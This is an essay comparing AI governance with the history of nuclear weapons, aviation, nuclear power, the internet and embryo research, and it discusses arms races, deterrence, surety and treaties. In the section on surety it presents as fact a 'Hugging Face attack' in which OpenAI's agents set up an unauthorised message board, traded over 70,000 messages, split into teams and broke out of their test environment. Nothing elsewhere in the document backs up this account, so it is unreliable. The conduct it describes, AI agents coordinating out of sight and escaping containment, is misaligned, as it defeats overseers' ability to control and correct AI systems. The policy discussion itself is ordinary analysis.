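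Hiroshima convinced people that atomic bombs were dangerous, but it did not make governments agree on what to do. The talks on international control failed, and Stalin sped up his own programme. A disaster that showed how powerful AI is might likewise make some governments want more of it.

Some acts of restraint have not needed a disaster. Nixon gave up biological weapons, and biologists paused gene-splicing experiments, without mass casualties to persuade them. The absence of an AI Hiroshima is therefore a good reason not to expect a repeat of early 1946, when officials briefly took very radical plans seriously, but a weaker reason to expect no restraint at all. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, uses "Hiroshima" as a name for a future AI catastrophe, but the cause of an AI disaster might be much harder to establish. Nobody doubted what had destroyed Hiroshima,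 whereas investigators needed 15 years to show what had happened at Sverdlovsk.

### When more weapons stop helping

A country with a secure second strike can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so extra warheads add little. In the 1960s the US Defense Department estimated that 400 warheads of one million tons each would destroy about 76% of Soviet industry and that 800 would destroy 77%. Deaths would rise from about 30% of the population to 39%, but 30% was already more than enough to deter an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the strategic value of AI would level off in the same way.

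AI Frontiers argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even a crude one changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees. A treaty on AI would therefore have no equally clear line between countries that have it and those that don't.

The lack of a plateau weakens one of the best arguments from 1949. Oppenheimer's committee could tell Truman that the existing atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, but a president asked to forgo a more capable AI model has no similar assurance that the present models are enough. The lack of a plateau also weakens hopes for an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, that treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in limiting the spread of the bomb.

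Even so, the nuclear plateau restrained governments less than the theory implies. The world's stockpile kept growing for some twenty years after those estimates. AI might also have limits that nobody has found yet. A government with missile submarines could still retaliate against a rival that had better AI, unless the AI helped the rival find the submarines. The lessons from the 1940s apply best to AI, because governments then also believed that a lead might be decisive and did not know how long it would last.

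### A bomb does not act on its own

Rebecca Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, compares AI with nuclear weapons using "surety", the military idea that American nuclear weapons should be safe, secure and under positive control, so that nobody can steal one or launch one by accident. AI companies, by contrast, make money by distributing their products quickly and widely. Gibbons argues that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they need the same protection, but she doubts this is possible.

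Her main example is the Hugging Face attack. Unlike warheads, which cannot plan their own escape, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. Before they did, they set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided themselves into teams.

This difference most weakens the lessons drawn from locks and launch codes. Those precautions keep unauthorised people away from a weapon, but an AI developer also has to worry about what the system itself will do. The difference also weakens the comparison with the 1942 calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite nitrogen in the atmosphere, because an AI system might search for gaps in a safety argument and exploit them, which nitrogen cannot do.

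Some nuclear precautions do guard against an intelligent insider. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with an American nuclear weapon, in case that person is a traitor or has become unstable. Developers can similarly have one AI system check another. But two copies of a model share the same hidden faults, which two people rarely do, so the checking system should be as different as possible from the one it supervises. Biological laboratories try to contain germs before they know exactly how dangerous they are, because an escaped germ spreads and evolves without anyone's orders. That precedent is also useful for AI, although a germ cannot plan its escape as an AI system might.

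### Does the comparison make a race more likely?

Some people object to the comparison because they think it encourages an AI race. The US Department of Energy wrote on X, "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN," according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, complains that such language makes any restraint on those companies look unpatriotic. An essay in Common Dreams treats the Manhattan Project as a warning and argues that safety does not come from outpacing rivals.

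The danger is real, but these examples do not show that the comparison causes the race. Companies would compete for customers without it. Officials may also invoke the Manhattan Project because they have already decided to race, in which case a different slogan would change little. But a president who thinks of AI as the next atomic bomb may be more willing to treat research as a military secret, and Zaidi and Dafoe found that secrecy probably harmed policymaking after the war. They listed the openness of AI research as a difference from nuclear work, but that difference has since narrowed because the leading companies now publish much less about how they build their best models.

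People also use this history to argue for restraint. According to the *Foreign Affairs* critique, Dario Amodei recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Richard Rhodes's history of the Manhattan Project, to Anthropic's staff and has compared himself with Szilard. Belfield's warning against imaginary races draws on the same book. The objection applies most strongly to the slogan, which leaves out the Franck report, the fact that the German project had already stalled, and everything after August 1945.

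### What a loose comparison can still teach

Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even when the two things are not much alike. She identifies three uses. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence and the security dilemma, that help people describe AI competition precisely, including where it differs from the Cold War. It provides cautionary examples of failed plans. It also makes bold proposals for AI easier to discuss, because officials once seriously considered handing every uranium mine to an international authority.

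The argument about cautions is the most convincing. For example, Jeffrey Ding studied American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that more complex safety technologies required more trust between the countries, because explaining them properly could expose sensitive information. This finding is useful to governments before they promise to share AI safeguards, whether or not AI is like a bomb.

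The other uses are riskier. A borrowed concept can carry hidden assumptions. For example, "mutual assured AI malfunction" may suggest that each side could see a threat as clearly as a missile launch. The plans of 1946 show that officials can propose bold measures, but those officials failed. Hatz also counts the finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI as a lesson. It is one, but researchers could often learn the same thing by studying AI directly.

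The history is also still worth reading for what it shows about human behaviour. Whatever the technology, officials can hide bad news, and experts can mistake a rival's silence for progress. In 1945 the physicist J. D. Bernal explained why the public had little hope that atomic energy would bring prosperity. People knew little about atoms, he wrote, but had "considerable experience of the behavior of men" (The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*).

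Some of the differences may make AI easier to govern. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other, and had less directly opposed interests, than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946.

### One history and many lessons

Nobody can run the Cold War again without the Baruch Plan or the Cuban crisis to see what changes. The *Foreign Affairs* critique warns that the comparison flatters the nuclear record, which owed a good deal to luck. During the Cuban crisis, for example, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence from a single history is. If the chance of nuclear war was *p* each year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one was

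(1 − *p*)⁸¹

If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 0.1%, the chance of going 81 years without one would be 92%. At 1% it would still be 44%, and at 3% about 8%. Eighty-one years without a nuclear war therefore make a very high yearly risk unlikely, but we can't use them to distinguish a safe system from one with a 1% chance of failure every year.

The critique also questions how much credit treaties deserve. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their nuclear weapons projects because of the cost. Taiwan and South Korea stopped under heavy American pressure. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid was ending. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the same article, stresses that determined governments usually got the bomb anyway. An AI agreement modelled only on the treaty's text would leave out much of what made the treaty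 work.

Zaidi and Dafoe advise readers who want to learn from a single case to study how decision makers responded to information, formed beliefs and chose strategies, rather than relying mainly on the outcome. The failure of 1946 involved dozens of decisions. Historians can ask, for instance, whether secrecy elsewhere causes mistakes like the planners' overestimate of the American stockpile. The advice helps, although decisions made by the same few people in the same year are not independent evidence. It also works less well for Moscow, where the historical record is thinner.

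A harder problem is that people choose the cases that suit them, or draw the lesson they want from a case everybody uses. For example, two accounts of why the Baruch Plan failed each describe part of what happened, but are used to support different lessons for AI. The former war planner in Townhall says the plan failed because the United States would not give up its lead for a promise, and concludes that the country should not freeze AI development now. Boudreaux and colleagues say it failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and conclude that an AI agreement has to look fair to rivals.

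In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) follows something like Zaidi and Dafoe's advice. He reads Rhodes's book to find out why the scientists kept going, and finds AI developers making similar arguments today. He concludes that superintelligence will very probably be built if it is feasible. That conclusion is too strong for his evidence, because he chose a project that succeeded. Germany never made a serious attempt at the bomb, Sweden stopped, and the United States gave up biological weapons that worked. A fair test would also count technologies that people abandoned, but abandoned projects leave fewer records and attract fewer readers.

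### Aviation, nuclear power and the internet

Analysts have compared AI with at least fifty things besides nuclear weapons, according to War on the Rocks. Zaidi and Dafoe consider aviation the next-best case for studying international control. Like AI, it was a commercial technology with obvious military uses. At the Geneva disarmament conference that opened in 1932, France proposed international control of civil aviation, partly because airliners could be turned into bombers, but the conference failed. In 1944 governments agreed to create a more modest body, now called the International Civil Aviation Organization, to set common technical and safety rules for civil flights. It did nothing to stop bombing, but it helped make flying very safe.

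Aviation also offers a different approach to accidents. In December 1974 an airliner hit a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same hill, and that airline had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, because NASA had no power to punish pilots. Regulators must also approve a new aircraft design before it carries passengers, but they can delegate too much of the checking. They let Boeing's own staff do much of it on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The weakness of comparing AI with aviation is that an aircraft design stays fairly stable for years and one crash kills a limited number of people.

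Private companies sell nuclear power, as they do AI, so in that respect it is a closer comparison than the bomb. Hatz's survey includes work by Trout on liability law as well as proposals for advance proof of safety. Many countries hold a reactor's operator liable for an accident no matter who caused it, require insurance, and cap the total claim. The government sometimes covers part of the rest. Similar rules for AI would give insurers a reason to inspect developers. But a cap leaves taxpayers or victims to bear the largest losses, and insurers have little experience to help them price coverage for an AI catastrophe.

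Using the internet as the model for AI would lead to almost the opposite approach. The internet spread with little licensing, and engineers agreed on most of its technical standards among themselves, often adding security later. In November 1988 a student's self-copying program disabled thousands of computers, and within weeks the Pentagon's research agency had funded an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University. People who expect AI to be an ordinary technology tend to find this history encouraging, since users gained a great deal and engineers repaired many faults as they appeared. But the same approach would be dangerous for AI if the first serious failure might be too large to repair.

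The review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* discusses Zaidi's history of aviation and atomic energy together with *AI Needs You*, a 2024 book by Verity Harding, who has worked at Google DeepMind. One of Harding's cases is the British debate over human embryo research after the first "test-tube baby" was born in 1978. A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a 14-day limit on growing embryos for research. In 1990, without a disaster forcing it to act, Parliament made the limit law and created a regulator that could refuse a licence. But any laboratory could check the limit by counting days, and Britain did not fear losing a war to a country with a longer limit.
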